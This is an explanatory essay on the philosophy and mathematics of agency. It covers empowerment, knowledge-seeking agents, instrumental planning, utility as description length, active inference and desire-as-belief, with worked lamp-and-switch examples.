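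The last two agents both care only about knowledge in some sense, and both could have the same information about the world. Yet the agent that wants to predict well shuts the world out, while the agent that wants to learn explores it. Active inference, which explains action as a way of making observations less surprising, faces a similar worry. What these agents know doesn't determine whether they will shut the world out or explore it.

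### Using as many options as possible

The maximum occupancy principle, proposed by Rubén Moreno-Bote and colleagues, favours using a variety of options as well as having them. Its agent maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\left[-\alpha \ln \pi(a_t|s_t) - \beta \ln p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The first term is large on average when the agent's choices vary, and the second when their results are hard to predict. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the importance of each term, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later steps count for less. A dead agent has no choices to vary, so the agent has a reason to find food and avoid danger. In simulations, agents of this kind played a form of hide-and-seek, and a cart "danced" with its pole through a wide range of angles.

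This agent would keep setting the lamp's switch at random, while the empowerment-seeker would leave it alone, but neither favours light over darkness.

| Quantity maximized | Lamp whose wiring the agent knows | Screen showing random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Equal value on or off | No value |
| Path entropy | Equal value on or off | Attractive |
| Information gain | No further value | No value once the agent knows it is noise |
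| Occupancy | Random switching | Attractive if $\beta$ is above zero |

Symmetry explains the second column. Exchanging the labels "on" and "off" leaves the lamp's dynamics unchanged, so any quantity computed from the dynamics alone must have the same value in both states. Knowing more about the wiring wouldn't help the agent choose between them, because nothing in the wiring distinguishes light from darkness.

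These agents do steer the lamp when the dynamics differ between its two states. Suppose turning the lamp off would jam the switch for good. The machine's empowerment is 1 bit while the lamp is on and 0 once it is off, so a machine that seeks empowerment leaves the lamp on. If turning it on would jam the switch, the same machine leaves it off.

### Is maximizing such a quantity a preference?

One objection is that all these agents have preferences. One prefers open squares to dead ends, and another prefers experiments to repetition. Their designers mostly agree. Klyubin and colleagues call empowerment a universal utility function, and Orseau describes knowledge-seeking as a utility function. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) defines a utility function for each knowledge-seeking agent and notes that only this function separates it from a reward-seeking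 agent of the same design, although the paper also says that knowledge-seeking removes the dependence on "extrinsic reward signals or utility functions".

A defender of the knowledge-based definition can reply that "maximize empowerment" specifies no particular outcome and doesn't mention open squares, movable boxes or lamps. The agent works out what to do from the dynamics, and its ranking of states changes when the dynamics change. This separates it from a machine whose builder stored the target "go to the middle of the maze". The two machines might behave identically in one maze, but if someone moved the walls, only the empowerment-seeker would look for a different place.

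The reply shows that an agent doesn't need a list of favoured outcomes before it meets its environment. Empowerment also avoids the emptiness of a utility function like $U_\pi$, because it is defined in advance and most systems don't maximize it.

But the dynamics don't completely determine empowerment. An agent that can't see the movable box has 5.93 bits of empowerment on every square of the grid, so it has no reason to approach the box. In a similar example from Klyubin and colleagues, turning a page with the left hand or the right counts as one result if the agent sees only the page, and as two if it also feels its hands. The designer's choice of sensors therefore partly determines which outcomes matter, as the choice of an ordinary utility function does. The horizon also affects empowerment, because a passage that offers few options over one step may lead to many rooms over ten.

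A more basic problem with the reply is that nothing in the dynamics determines whether an agent should seek more empowerment or less. A second machine could compute the same values and head for the nearest dead end. It would know as much as the first and would also change its behaviour if someone moved the walls. The two machines differ only in whether they maximize or minimize empowerment, which their builders had to decide.

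So these designs do need something besides knowledge, but it can be as little as one short instruction that works in every environment. The agent works out the rest from the dynamics. Whether it had a preference from the start depends on the definition. It did if a preference is whatever makes it choose one action over another, but if a preference is an ordering of the states in a particular maze, the agent acquires one by studying the maze.

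### Plans that serve almost any goal

To explain why these quantities are worth maximizing, Klyubin and colleagues point to money, which lets a person do many different things, and to status, which gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates. They suggest that pursuing such things is a good rule of thumb for somebody who doesn't know what else to do.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Ramana Kumar make a related claim about planners in their post *P₂B* (short for "Plan to P₂B Better"). They define a planner as a system that uses a world model to predict the consequences of its actions and then takes actions with good consequences, or one that behaves much like this. They argue that for almost any goal, a planner does well to ensure more or better planning towards that goal. Staying alive lets it keep planning, collecting data improves its model, and acquiring money gives it more options. Other writers had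 listed these aims separately, but Kokotajlo and Kumar treat them as instances of a single aim.

Their most ordinary example is a person who glances up from a phone while walking through a building. The glance shows where the door handle is, so the person can plan better a moment later. An onlooker could predict the glance without knowing whether the person was heading for a meeting or going home.

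A machine whose goal is to have a lamp on and one whose goal is to have it off will both begin by finding out how the switch is wired. An observer who knows only that a machine has some goal for the lamp can predict that it will test the switch, but not whether it will leave the lamp on or off, because that depends on the goal.

Kokotajlo and Kumar accept that their definitions of "planner" and "better" are broad enough to make the claim close to trivial, but defend it as a useful way of organizing the subject. One commenter objected that one could equally say planning serves the acquisition of resources, because a better planner can use resources it couldn't use before. This objection seems fair but makes little difference to the prediction. A more important limit, which one of the two authors concedes in the discussion, is that a system with no goals at all has no useful intermediate goals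 either, even ones like acquiring data or money that help with almost any goal.

Their argument therefore explains why an observer often doesn't need to know the agent's goal, but it doesn't show that the agent can act without one. They also expect some agents to come to pursue money or learning for its own sake, because these were so often useful. Such an agent would come to resemble one that maximizes empowerment or information gain, even though it began with a different goal.

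### Knowing without steering

An encyclopedia contains a lot of information about what actions lead to, but it doesn't act on any of it. An agent usually has four distinct things: a goal, the capacity to carry out actions, awareness of its situation, and the ability to plan. For example, a person who wants tea has hands, knows where the kettle is, and can work out that the next step is to go downstairs and switch it on.

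Knowledge, planning, goals and action can come from different systems. A route-finding program has a map of the roads and can plan a journey between any two addresses, but somebody has to enter the destination and somebody has to drive. A management consultant may understand a firm's situation and plan its next steps, while the firm supplies the goal and the staff. The executor of a will plans and acts to achieve a goal set by someone who has died.

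People can also plan for goals they don't have. A homeowner who wonders how a burglar would get in works out a plan for burglary, then uses it to choose better locks. A burglar could use the same knowledge and planning to break in. It is less clear whether engineers could build a very capable planner with no aims of its own. A consultant can set personal interests aside, but clients still worry about conflicts of interest. Training a system to plan might also give it aims by accident.

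Even a complete world model cannot affect the lamp unless something connects the model to the switch. A wiring diagram on the wall of the lamp room contains everything there is to know about the switch, but to use it, a machine needs an arm and a rule that turns the entry "straight" or "crossed" into a movement. A machine with such a rule may still not steer the lamp, since most rules for the three-colour lamp respond to the wiring without favouring any colour.

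To control the lamp reliably, the rule also has to favour the same result under different wirings. The choice of result can come from a stored target, a request, or a coin tossed just beforehand. It can even come from the dynamics, if these differ between the possible results and the builder has decided which differences count and in which direction. A machine with none of these can know exactly how to produce light or darkness but have no basis for choosing between them.

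## Whether preferences can be rewritten as beliefs

Knowledge might be enough for agency if a machine's preference for light or darkness could itself be a belief. Some researchers have rewritten utility functions as probability distributions, which are the usual way to represent beliefs. Some philosophers have argued that wanting something is just believing it would be good.

### Utility as the length of a description

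A code gives each possible outcome a string of binary digits. Messages are shortest on average if common outcomes have short strings, as in Morse code, where "e" takes one signal and "q" takes four. If outcome $x$ has probability $P(x)$, the best code describes it in about $-\log_2 P(x)$ bits. An outcome with probability 1/8, for example, takes 3 bits.

Wentworth uses this to connect utility with probability in his post *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*. He imagines a code designed for a world in which there is probably a house on a certain site. In this code, a finished house has a short description and a pile of lumber has a long one, so anyone who builds the house shortens the description of the site. The code fits the site the builder wants rather than the site as the builder found it.

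To do this for any utility function $u$, we choose a positive number $a$ and define a distribution $M_2$ over the outcomes:

$$M_2(x) = \frac{e^{a\,u(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x e^{a\,u(x)}$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now let $M_1$ be the distribution of outcomes that an action actually leads to. If we describe those outcomes in the code designed for $M_2$, the average length in bits is

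$$-\sum_x M_1(x)\log_2 M_2(x) \;=\; \log_2 Z \;-\; \frac{a}{\ln 2}\,E_{M_1}[u]$$

Neither $Z$ nor $a$ depends on the action, so the action with the shortest expected description is also the one with the highest expected utility. Any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can also be turned into a utility function by taking its logarithm.

The average length also splits into two parts:

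$$-\sum_x M_1(x)\log_2 M_2(x) \;=\; H(M_1) + D(M_1\,\|\,M_2)$$

The entropy $H(M_1)$ is the length under the best code for $M_1$. The divergence $D(M_1\|M_2)$ is the number of extra bits we use because the code was designed for $M_2$ instead. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

All this assumes that $Z$ is finite, which is guaranteed if there are finitely many outcomes. Wentworth doesn't state this assumption in the post, but a reviewer and several commenters raise it. If utility is the number of paperclips in the world and there is no upper limit, $Z$ is infinite and $M_2$ doesn't exist. (Very bad outcomes don't cause this problem, because their probabilities approach zero.) In response, Wentworth leaves out $Z$ and compares only differences in length. Each outcome then has an infinitely long description, but one can still be two bits longer than another. This preserves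 the agent's choices, but the result is not a probability distribution, so it is a poor candidate for a belief.

### Matching a distribution and maximizing utility

Suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 1 and 2. If we set $a = \ln 2$, each unit of utility doubles an outcome's probability and shortens its description by one bit. The probabilities under $M_2$ are then 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and the descriptions take 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits.

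| What the action leads to | Expected utility | Expected length (bits) | Entropy (bits) | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility 0 with chance 0.4, utility 2 with chance 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.61 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Utility 2 for certain | 2 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Utilities 0, 1 and 2 with chances 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 | 1.43 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 0 |

An agent that minimizes the whole length makes the best outcome certain, while an agent that minimizes only the divergence would prefer to match $M_2$ exactly, even though it gives up more than half a unit of utility by doing so. The second agent even prefers the gamble in the first row to the certainty of the best outcome. Describing every utility maximizer as trying to make the world look like $M_2$ is therefore misleading.

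Wentworth knows this and offers a way to hold the entropy fixed so that only the divergence can vary. In the case of the lamp machines, if a lit lamp has utility 1 and a dark one 0, $M_2$ gives them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The aiming machine's lamp is always on, so its divergence from $M_2$ is 0.58 bits. The coin machine's lamp is on half the time, so its divergence is only 0.08 bits, and the coin machine does better by divergence alone.

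Now suppose someone also tosses a coin in the aiming machine's room, the machine ignores it, and we record the coin along with the lamp in both rooms. We extend $M_2$ to treat heads and tails as equally likely. Both machines now produce 1 bit of entropy. The aiming machine's divergence is still 0.58 bits, but the coin machine's rises to 1.08, so the ranking by divergence agrees with the ranking by utility.

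The method is sound, but $M_2$ then has to cover every coin or die that any available action might use. Choosing a large $a$ also reduces the problem. At ten bits per unit of utility, $M_2$ gives the lit lamp a probability of 1,024/1,025, and a machine that matches it almost always leaves the lamp on.

### Finding utilities from probabilities

Wentworth starts with a utility function and derives a distribution that the agent may never bring about. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, start instead with the probabilities of what a system does. If the system is more likely to produce A than B, they propose to say that this is because A is more desirable. They make three assumptions about utility:

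- The utility of every event is a real number.
- The utility of two events together is the utility of the first plus the utility of the second given the first, apart from a constant. For example, the utility of coffee and a croissant is the utility of coffee plus that of a croissant for someone who already has coffee.
- A more probable event has a higher utility.

Ortega and Braun prove that only one kind of formula satisfies all three:

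$$U = \alpha \log_2 P + \beta$$

where $\alpha$ is positive. The main step is easy to follow if we set the constant $\beta$ to zero. Suppose $n$ independent events each have probability $p$. The chance that they all happen is $p^n$, and by the second assumption their joint utility is $n$ times the utility of one. Utility must therefore turn powers into multiples, and among increasing functions only logarithms do that.

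Ortega and Braun call $\alpha$ the temperature, by analogy with physics. For a given utility function, a system at a low temperature nearly always produces the best outcome, and a system at a high temperature produces all outcomes about equally often. At temperatures in between, a system's probabilities maximize expected utility plus $\alpha$ times the entropy. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. So an agent of this kind matches $M_2$, as in the last row of the table, instead of maximizing utility.

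Ortega and Braun do this deliberately, to model agents for whom finding the best action takes a lot of computation. Such an agent starts from a default behaviour and departs from it only as far as the gain in utility justifies the extra computation. If the computation required is ignored, the model reduces to ordinary utility maximization.

The formula is much less convincing as a way to discover what a system prefers. Suppose nine rooms in ten have straight wiring. The fixed machine's lamp then ends up on 90% of the time, and applying the formula to the lamp with $\alpha = 1$ gives the machine a preference for light of $\log_2 9$, or about 3.2 units. If the two wirings become equally common, this preference disappears, although the machine hasn't changed. The third assumption guarantees that whatever usually happens is desirable, so it has the same weakness as the utility function $U_\pi$,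 which fits any policy.

### Active inference

Active inference, a neuroscientific theory of perception and action due largely to Karl Friston, represents preferences as expectations. A person's model of the world gives a high probability to being well fed and hydrated. When observations don't fit the model, the person can act to change the world so that they do. As *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* puts it, "if you search out things you expect, you will avoid surprises". The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability under the model, which is its length in the best code for that model. Wentworth noticed that active inference resembled the argument in his own post, and guessed that Friston had probably already said everything in it.

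The agent chooses the action $a$ with the lowest expected free energy, $G$. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, gives the formula for an agent that can see the state $s$ of its environment:

$$G(a) = D\big(P(s|a)\,\|\,P(s|C)\big) = \underbrace{-E\left[\log P(s|C)\right]}_{\text{expected surprise}} \;-\; \underbrace{H\left[P(s|a)\right]}_{\text{entropy}}$$

$P(s|a)$ is what the agent predicts will happen if it takes action $a$, and $P(s|C)$ is the distribution it prefers. Expected surprise is the expected length from before, with $P(s|C)$ in place of $M_2$. But the agent subtracts the entropy, so it minimizes the divergence alone. If its preferred distribution were 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, it would choose the gamble over getting the best outcome for certain.

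Usually an agent can't see the state and must infer it from observations $o$. In that case, expected free energy is

$$G(a) = \underbrace{D\big(P(s|a)\,\|\,P(s|C)\big)}_{\text{risk}} \;+\; \underbrace{E\left[H[P(o|s)]\right]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Risk is the divergence between predicted and preferred states. Ambiguity is how unpredictable the observations would be to someone who knew the state. Suppose a machine can view its lamp through clear glass, or through frosted glass that makes any lamp look lit half the time. The ambiguity is 0 bits for the clear glass and 1 bit for the frosted, so the machine uses the clear glass. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compares this to people looking for lost keys under a streetlight, where they can at least tell whether the keys are there.

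With some further assumptions, the same quantity can take another form:

$$G(a) = -\underbrace{E\left[\log P(o|C)\right]}_{\text{extrinsic value}} \;-\; \underbrace{E\left[D\big(P(s|o)\,\|\,P(s|a)\big)\right]}_{\text{intrinsic value}}$$

Extrinsic value is high when the agent expects observations it prefers. It is an expected utility under Wentworth's translation. Intrinsic value is how much the agent expects to learn about the state from its next observation. Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent maximizes this information gain.

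In *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control*, Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) trace this kind of curiosity to the entropy term, the part of the objective that expected utility leaves out. An agent that only maximizes the probability of what it wants has no separate reason to learn. An agent that minimizes a divergence also tries to keep its future observations varied, and it can do this by going where they depend on something it doesn't yet know. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) compares this to seeking empowerment.

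### The dark room

Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker would shut out the world to make its observations predictable, and critics think an active inference agent should similarly avoid surprise by finding a dark room and staying there. In a passage quoted in a review of the textbook *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that because this life has limited appeal, perception and action must be for something more than reducing surprise.

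*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives the standard reply, that surprise depends on the agent's model. Suppose a person's model gives the dark room a probability of 1/1,000 and each of 64 street scenes a probability of 1/100. The room always looks the same, so its entropy is 0 bits, but its surprise is about 10 bits. A street that shows the 64 scenes equally often has an entropy of 6 bits but an average surprise of only 6.6 bits, so the person should go outside. For a bat whose model gives darkness a probability of 1/2, the room's surprise is only 1 bit.

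Another reply is that agents leave the dark room because they are optimistic about finding information and useful things outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* rejects this reply. An agent that settles in a dark room because it expects to be in one follows its expectations just as faithfully as one that leaves, and it isn't being especially optimistic.

The standard reply answers the objection, but only by building what the person wants into the model. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* explicitly distinguishes active inference with preferences from active inference without them. Someone in a laboratory who has to judge which way some dots are moving, and has no preference about the answer, needs only an accurate model of the dots. Outside the laboratory, prior preferences keep a person out of the dark room. An agent that minimized surprise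 under a model containing only accurate forecasts would have nothing to keep it out.

### Whether one theory contains the other

Da Costa and colleagues claim that active inference "englobes" the principles of expected utility theory, and that one could in principle rewrite any reinforcement learning algorithm that meets its assumptions as an active inference algorithm. Kuhn uses the term "subsumption thesis" for the idea that active inference includes expected utility as a special case, and argues against it.

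Much of the argument is about a T-shaped maze. One of the top arms pays the agent $1,000 for each move it spends there, and the other costs it $1,000. The agent starts in the middle and has two moves. It doesn't know which arm is which, but it can find out from a cue at the bottom.

| Plan | Total over two moves | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Read the cue, then go to the paying arm | $1,000 | $1,000 |
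| Try an arm, then go to or stay in the paying arm | $2,000 or $0 | $1,000 |
| Stay in the middle, then guess | $1,000 or −$1,000 | $0 |

In Da Costa and colleagues' simulation, the active inference agent reads the cue. The reward-maximizing agent chooses its first move at random, because every first move has an average reward of zero, so it stays in the middle a quarter of the time. They conclude that maximizing reward gives an agent no reason to value information and no aversion to risk.

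The first conclusion doesn't follow. Their reward-maximizer ignores the cue because it considers only one move at a time. An agent that maximized the total over both moves would never stay in the middle. Kuhn makes a similar point about an earlier version of the maze, in which the agent can't leave an arm once it has entered. Guessing gives an even chance of a win or a loss, and reading the cue guarantees a win, so a utility maximizer with no aversion to risk would read it.

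Kuhn points out that economists have long represented risk aversion with a utility function that rises more slowly as rewards grow. If utility is the square root of the reward in thousands of dollars, the certain $1,000 is worth 1 and the gamble between $2,000 and nothing is worth about 0.71. Da Costa and colleagues anticipate such a reply. They accept that a small penalty for the middle of the maze and a loss of $1,001 instead of $1,000 would make the reward-maximizer read the cue, but they object that a loss of $1,005 would work equally well in the maze and might lead to different behaviour elsewhere. The objection to adjusting rewards by hand is fair, but somebody also has to choose an active inference agent's preferred distribution.

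Kuhn's own example supports the opposite conclusion. A paraglider can climb a low mountain, with a 60% chance of reaching a height of 1 km, or a tall one, with a 40% chance of reaching 1.5 km. Failure on either leaves the paraglider at the bottom of a chasm, at a height of 0. Both climbs have an average height of 0.6 km. They also have the same entropy, because each has a 60–40 split. If the preferred distribution is proportional to $e$ raised to the power of the height, the two climbs have the same expected free energy and the active inference agent is indifferent. A utility maximizer could prefer either one, depending on its utility function. If utility is the square root of the height, the low mountain has the higher expected utility, at 0.6 compared with 0.49. If utility is the square of the height, the tall one does, at 0.9 compared with 0.6.

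The example shows that active inference doesn't always favour the safer option. But an active inference agent could copy the cautious paraglider's attitude by basing its preferred distribution on the square root of height. Kuhn considers this, and thinks utility functions that differ between agents would fit badly with a theory that claims to derive behaviour from physics.

Kuhn also connects the two theories through a later version of Ortega and Braun's approach, in which an agent maximizes utility with a limited capacity to deliberate. If its preferred distribution doesn't depend on the action, this agent minimizes the same divergence as an active inference agent that can see the state. When the state is hidden, their objectives differ by one term. The boundedly rational agent's objective rewards observations that stay unpredictable even when the state is known. Unlike the active inference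 agent, it therefore doesn't avoid ambiguous observations, such as a view through frosted glass, just because they are ambiguous. Kuhn concludes that active inference can cover agents whose utility is their reward, but not expected utility theory as economists use it.

The broader claim that active inference is universal also depends on what counts as a preference. Da Costa and colleagues assume that agent and environment follow a random process with countably many possible histories, and that a detailed enough description of the environment determines what the agent senses and does. They then interpret the probabilities of what will happen, given the agent's history so far, as the agent's preferences. As with Ortega and Braun's formula, the mathematics applies very widely, even to a rock, because it equates what is wanted with what is likely.

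Da Costa and colleagues require an agent's designer to supply two models. The prediction model gives the probability of states and observations for each course of action, and the preference model gives higher probability to the states and observations the agent prefers. The two must agree on how states produce observations, but otherwise the designer can change either one separately. Two machines with identical prediction models of a lamp and its switch could therefore act differently, one turning the lamp on and the other turning it off, because their preference models differ. Both models have the form of a belief, but the agent still needs both.

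### Desire as belief about what is good

Hume's opponents propose that the belief that moves someone to act is a belief about what would be good. David Lewis discussed someone who votes for the better of two job candidates, believing that this would be good, despite wanting the other as a colleague. Lewis replied on Hume's behalf that this voter also has a desire, though an unenthusiastic one, to hire the best candidate.

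Lewis's formal argument is harder to answer. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, explain it as follows. Let $C(A)$ be a rational agent's degree of belief in a proposition $A$, and let $V(A)$ be how desirable the agent finds $A$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $\mathring{A}$ be the proposition that $A$ would be good. The thesis that Lewis attacks is that, whatever the agent's evidence,

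$$V(A) = C(\mathring{A})$$

Suppose the agent learns that $A$ is true. In the decision theory Lewis uses, the desirability of $A$ is the average value of the ways $A$ could be true, weighted by their probabilities given $A$. Learning $A$ doesn't change those probabilities, so Lewis takes $V(A)$ to stay the same. But the agent's degree of belief in $\mathring{A}$, which was $C(\mathring{A})$, becomes $C(\mathring{A}|A)$. The thesis therefore requires $C(\mathring{A}|A)$ and $C(\mathring{A})$ to be equal, and to remain equal after any further evidence.

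$C(\mathring{A})$ and $C(\mathring{A}|A)$ won't remain equal. Let $A$ be "the lamp is lit" and $\mathring{A}$ be "it would be good for the lamp to be lit". At first the agent thinks that each is as likely as not, independently of the other, so $C(\mathring{A})$ and $C(\mathring{A}|A)$ are both 1/2. A reliable caretaker then says that at least one of the two propositions is true. This rules out the case in which both are false and leaves three equally likely cases. $\mathring{A}$ is true in two of the three, so $C(\mathring{A})$ is now 2/3. But $\mathring{A}$ is true in only one of the two cases in which the lamp is lit, so $C(\mathring{A}|A)$ is still 1/2, and $V(A)$ can't equal both.

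Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, was among the first to respond that Lewis had refuted an implausible version of the thesis and that better versions survive. One such version makes the belief conditional, so that $V(A) = C(\mathring{A}|A)$. In the example, both sides stay at 1/2 throughout. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, allows for degrees of goodness and equates how much a rational person desires something with its expected goodness. This is consistent with decision theory, but Broome thinks that both Hume's followers and their opponents should accept it. It therefore doesn't show that a belief takes the place of the desire, since one could accept it and still hold that people call things good because they want them.

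Others have questioned the decision theory Lewis used. Byrne and Hájek, in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, argue that his objections fail if desirability depends on what $A$ would cause instead of what it is evidence for. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, replies that the objections still hold in most versions of causal decision theory, and that the one version that avoids them is objectionable on other grounds. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) shows that Lewis's assumption that learning $A$ doesn't change its desirability conflicts with the standard form of the decision theory he used. But it also refutes every version of the thesis that allows only two levels of goodness, without relying on that assumption.

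Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's results but question his assumption that $\mathring{A}$ is the same proposition whatever the agent believes and wants. If "good" means "I approve of it", $\mathring{A}$ is a different proposition for different people, and for the same person after a change of mind. When the caretaker's report changes the agent's probabilities, it may also change which proposition "it would be good for the lamp to be lit" expresses, so the equation can still hold.

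Lewis foresaw this and thought it too easy. For nearly any degree of desire, there is some proposition that the agent believes to exactly that degree, but there is no reason to read that proposition as "$A$ is objectively good". Hájek and Pettit answer that ethical theories can provide a reason. For example, many consequentialists think the right action is the one with the best expected results given the agent's own probability estimates, so what "right" refers to depends on the agent's beliefs.

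Their loophole is real, but it doesn't help much with the question of whether an agent could do without preferences. If believing that light is good means believing that one approves of light, the belief is about an attitude of approval that the agent must already have. The version based on "right" avoids this problem, but an agent that knows its own probabilities and can do the calculation is certain whether an action has the best expected results. Its degree of belief is therefore 0 or 1, while desires vary in strength.

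### What the translation leaves unchanged

Lewis's argument doesn't apply to Wentworth's translation, because $M_2$ is not the agent's own belief distribution. An agent that maximizes expected utility has an estimate of $M_1$, which represents what it thinks its actions will lead to, and it compares this estimate with $M_2$. The translation changes only $M_2$, whereas the Jeffrey-Bolker theorem leaves some freedom to change an agent's probabilities and utilities together. The translation is mathematically correct whenever $Z$ is finite. It also puts preferences and information in the same units, which Wentworth hopes will lead to coherence theorems that use entropy instead of money as the measure.

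It doesn't follow that $M_2$ is a belief, because beliefs change with the evidence and $M_2$ must not. Suppose a machine starts with a probability of 2/3 for a lit lamp, as if it had seen two lit lamps and one dark one, and updates this number by counting. After seven more dark lamps, the number is 2/10. This is a sensible revision if the number is a forecast, but a machine that used it as $M_2$ would now favour darkness and start turning lamps off. Active inference has the same problem. Someone who has spent a year in a dark room has excellent evidence that tomorrow will be dark, but the standard reply to the dark room objection requires the "expectation" of light to persist despite that evidence.

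These probabilities also differ from ordinary beliefs because $a$ can be chosen freely. With one bit per unit of utility, the best of the three outcomes had a probability of 4/7, or 57%. With two bits per unit, the probability is 16/21, or 76%. A utility maximizer makes the same choices in either case, and no observation could show which figure is more accurate. But if one forecaster says 57% and another says 76%, a long enough record will show which of them is better calibrated.

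Both differences come from the direction of fit. If the lamps in a building are dark more often than a machine predicted, its estimate of $M_1$ was wrong and should be changed. If they are dark more often than $M_2$ specifies, nothing is wrong with $M_2$, and the machine should move some switches. By Smith's test, $M_2$ is a desire, although it is written as a probability distribution.

So a defender of the knowledge-based definition can't use the translation to show that an agent needs only knowledge, because there is no fact about the lamp that $M_2$ could be knowledge of. The translation does show that how a system stores a number doesn't determine whether the number is a belief or a preference. A machine might store its forecast and its target as two probabilities side by side. If a technician swapped their roles, the machine would keep predicting light two-thirds of the time whatever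 it saw, and would try to bring about whatever it had seen most often.

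## Whether beliefs and preferences can be told apart from outside

An observer who sees only a machine's behaviour has to infer its beliefs and preferences together, and many combinations of the two lead to the same choices. A technician who opens the machine may be able to see which stored number it uses as a forecast and which as a target.

### Two machines that always agree

Suppose two machines must each set a lamp's switch without trying it first. "Up" lights the lamp if the wiring is straight, and "down" lights it if the wiring is crossed. The partial machine considers the two wirings equally likely, but it values a lit lamp at 4 if the wiring is straight and 1 if it is crossed. The confident machine thinks straight wiring is 80% likely and values a lit lamp at 2.5 either way. A dark lamp is worth 0 to both. After they choose, an inspector who is right 90% of the time reports that the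 wiring is crossed, and both machines choose again.

| | Partial machine | Confident machine |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of straight wiring | 50% | 80% |
| Value of a lit lamp, straight and crossed | 4 and 1 | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| Chance times value, straight and crossed | 2 and 0.5 | 2 and 0.5 |
| Chance of straight wiring after the report | 10% | 31% |
| Chance times value after the report | 0.4 and 0.9 | 0.77 and 1.73 |

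Both machines put the switch up at first and down after the report. They would also agree about any other option, because an option that lights the lamp with chance $x$ in straight rooms and $y$ in crossed rooms is worth $2x + 0.5y$ to both before the report. The report changes their products by different amounts, but the resulting ratio is 4 to 9 for both machines. They will therefore keep agreeing as long as they receive the same evidence and judge its reliability in the same way.

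The general rule is that an observer can multiply the probability of each state $s$ by any positive number $k(s)$ and divide the utilities in that state by the same number:

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(s) = \sum_s \big[p(s)\,k(s)\big]\left[\frac{u(s)}{k(s)}\right]$$

After rescaling, the first bracket gives a new set of probabilities and the second a new set of utilities. The observer can attribute almost any beliefs to the agent by choosing $k$, provided those beliefs give nonzero probability to the same states as the original probabilities do.

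The partial machine has state-dependent utility, meaning that the same result is worth more in one state than in another. Savage's theorem yields a unique probability because it assumes this never happens. An observer who made that assumption about the partial machine would conclude that it assigns an 80% probability to straight wiring, and could not detect the mistake from the machine's choices.

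One could try to avoid the problem by counting "a lit lamp in a straight-wired room" as an outcome of its own. Wolfgang Schwarz notes in *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics* that Savage's separation of states from consequences matters little technically if the consequences include everything the agent may care about. But Savage's theorem would then require impossible acts, as with the bathing suit at the beach.

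Bets that pay in something else don't separate beliefs from preferences either. Suppose the partial machine is indifferent between getting a unit of battery charge if the wiring is straight and getting one if it is crossed. It may consider the wirings equally likely and value charge the same in both. It may also be 80% confident that the wiring is straight, and value a unit of charge at 0.625 in straight rooms and 2.5 in crossed ones. To rule out the second possibility, the observer must already know that charge is worth the same to the machine in both.

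### Rotating probability into value

The two machines have the same preferences about switch positions, but their preferences might differ if they could also choose the wiring. The partial machine would rather light a lamp in a straight-wired room, while the confident machine would have no preference between rooms. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory includes such preferences between propositions about the world. Taking them into account leaves an observer less freedom in attributing beliefs and preferences to each machine, though some freedom remains.

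In *Probability is real and value is complex*, Abram Demski builds on observations by Vladimir Nesov and Scott Garrabrant to describe geometrically what Jeffrey's theory leaves open. He draws each event as an arrow. Its horizontal length is the event's probability $P$, and its height is $Q = P \times V$, where $V$ is the event's expected utility. To combine two events that can't both happen, he adds their arrows. An arrow's slope is $Q/P = V$, so the agent prefers events whose arrows have greater slopes.

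Rotating all the arrows by the same angle changes their probabilities and values but not the order of their slopes, as long as every probability stays positive. The new probabilities and values therefore describe the same preferences.

In Demski's example, a traveller can go left or right. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. The two worlds are equally likely, and for simplicity we also give each path a probability of 1/2. The table shows the effect of a 30-degree rotation, with the new probabilities rescaled to sum to 1.

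| Event | Probability before | Value before | Probability after | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, go left | 25% | 1 | 11% | 3.73 |
| Left World, go right | 25% | −1 | 39% | −0.27 |
| Right World, go left | 25% | −0.5 | 32% | 0.06 |
| Right World, go right | 25% | 0.5 | 18% | 1.51 |

Going left has an expected value of 0.25 before the rotation and 0.97 after it. Going right has −0.25 before and 0.29 after. The traveller goes left in both cases. (Demski gives the gap between the two paths in Right World after the rotation as 0.9, but it is about 1.5.)

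The rotated beliefs are strange because the traveller's own choice becomes evidence about which world the traveller is in. Left World has a probability of 25% if the traveller goes left and 69% if the traveller goes right. When a commenter objected, Demski agreed that this was peculiar but said that it follows from the axioms. An observer could exclude the rotated description by making the sensible assumption that the traveller doesn't treat a choice of path as evidence about the world, but that is an assumption about the traveller's beliefs.

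The values here all lie between −1 and 1, so any rotation of less than 45 degrees keeps the probabilities positive. If the values had neither an upper nor a lower limit, no rotation would be possible, and the preferences would determine the probabilities.

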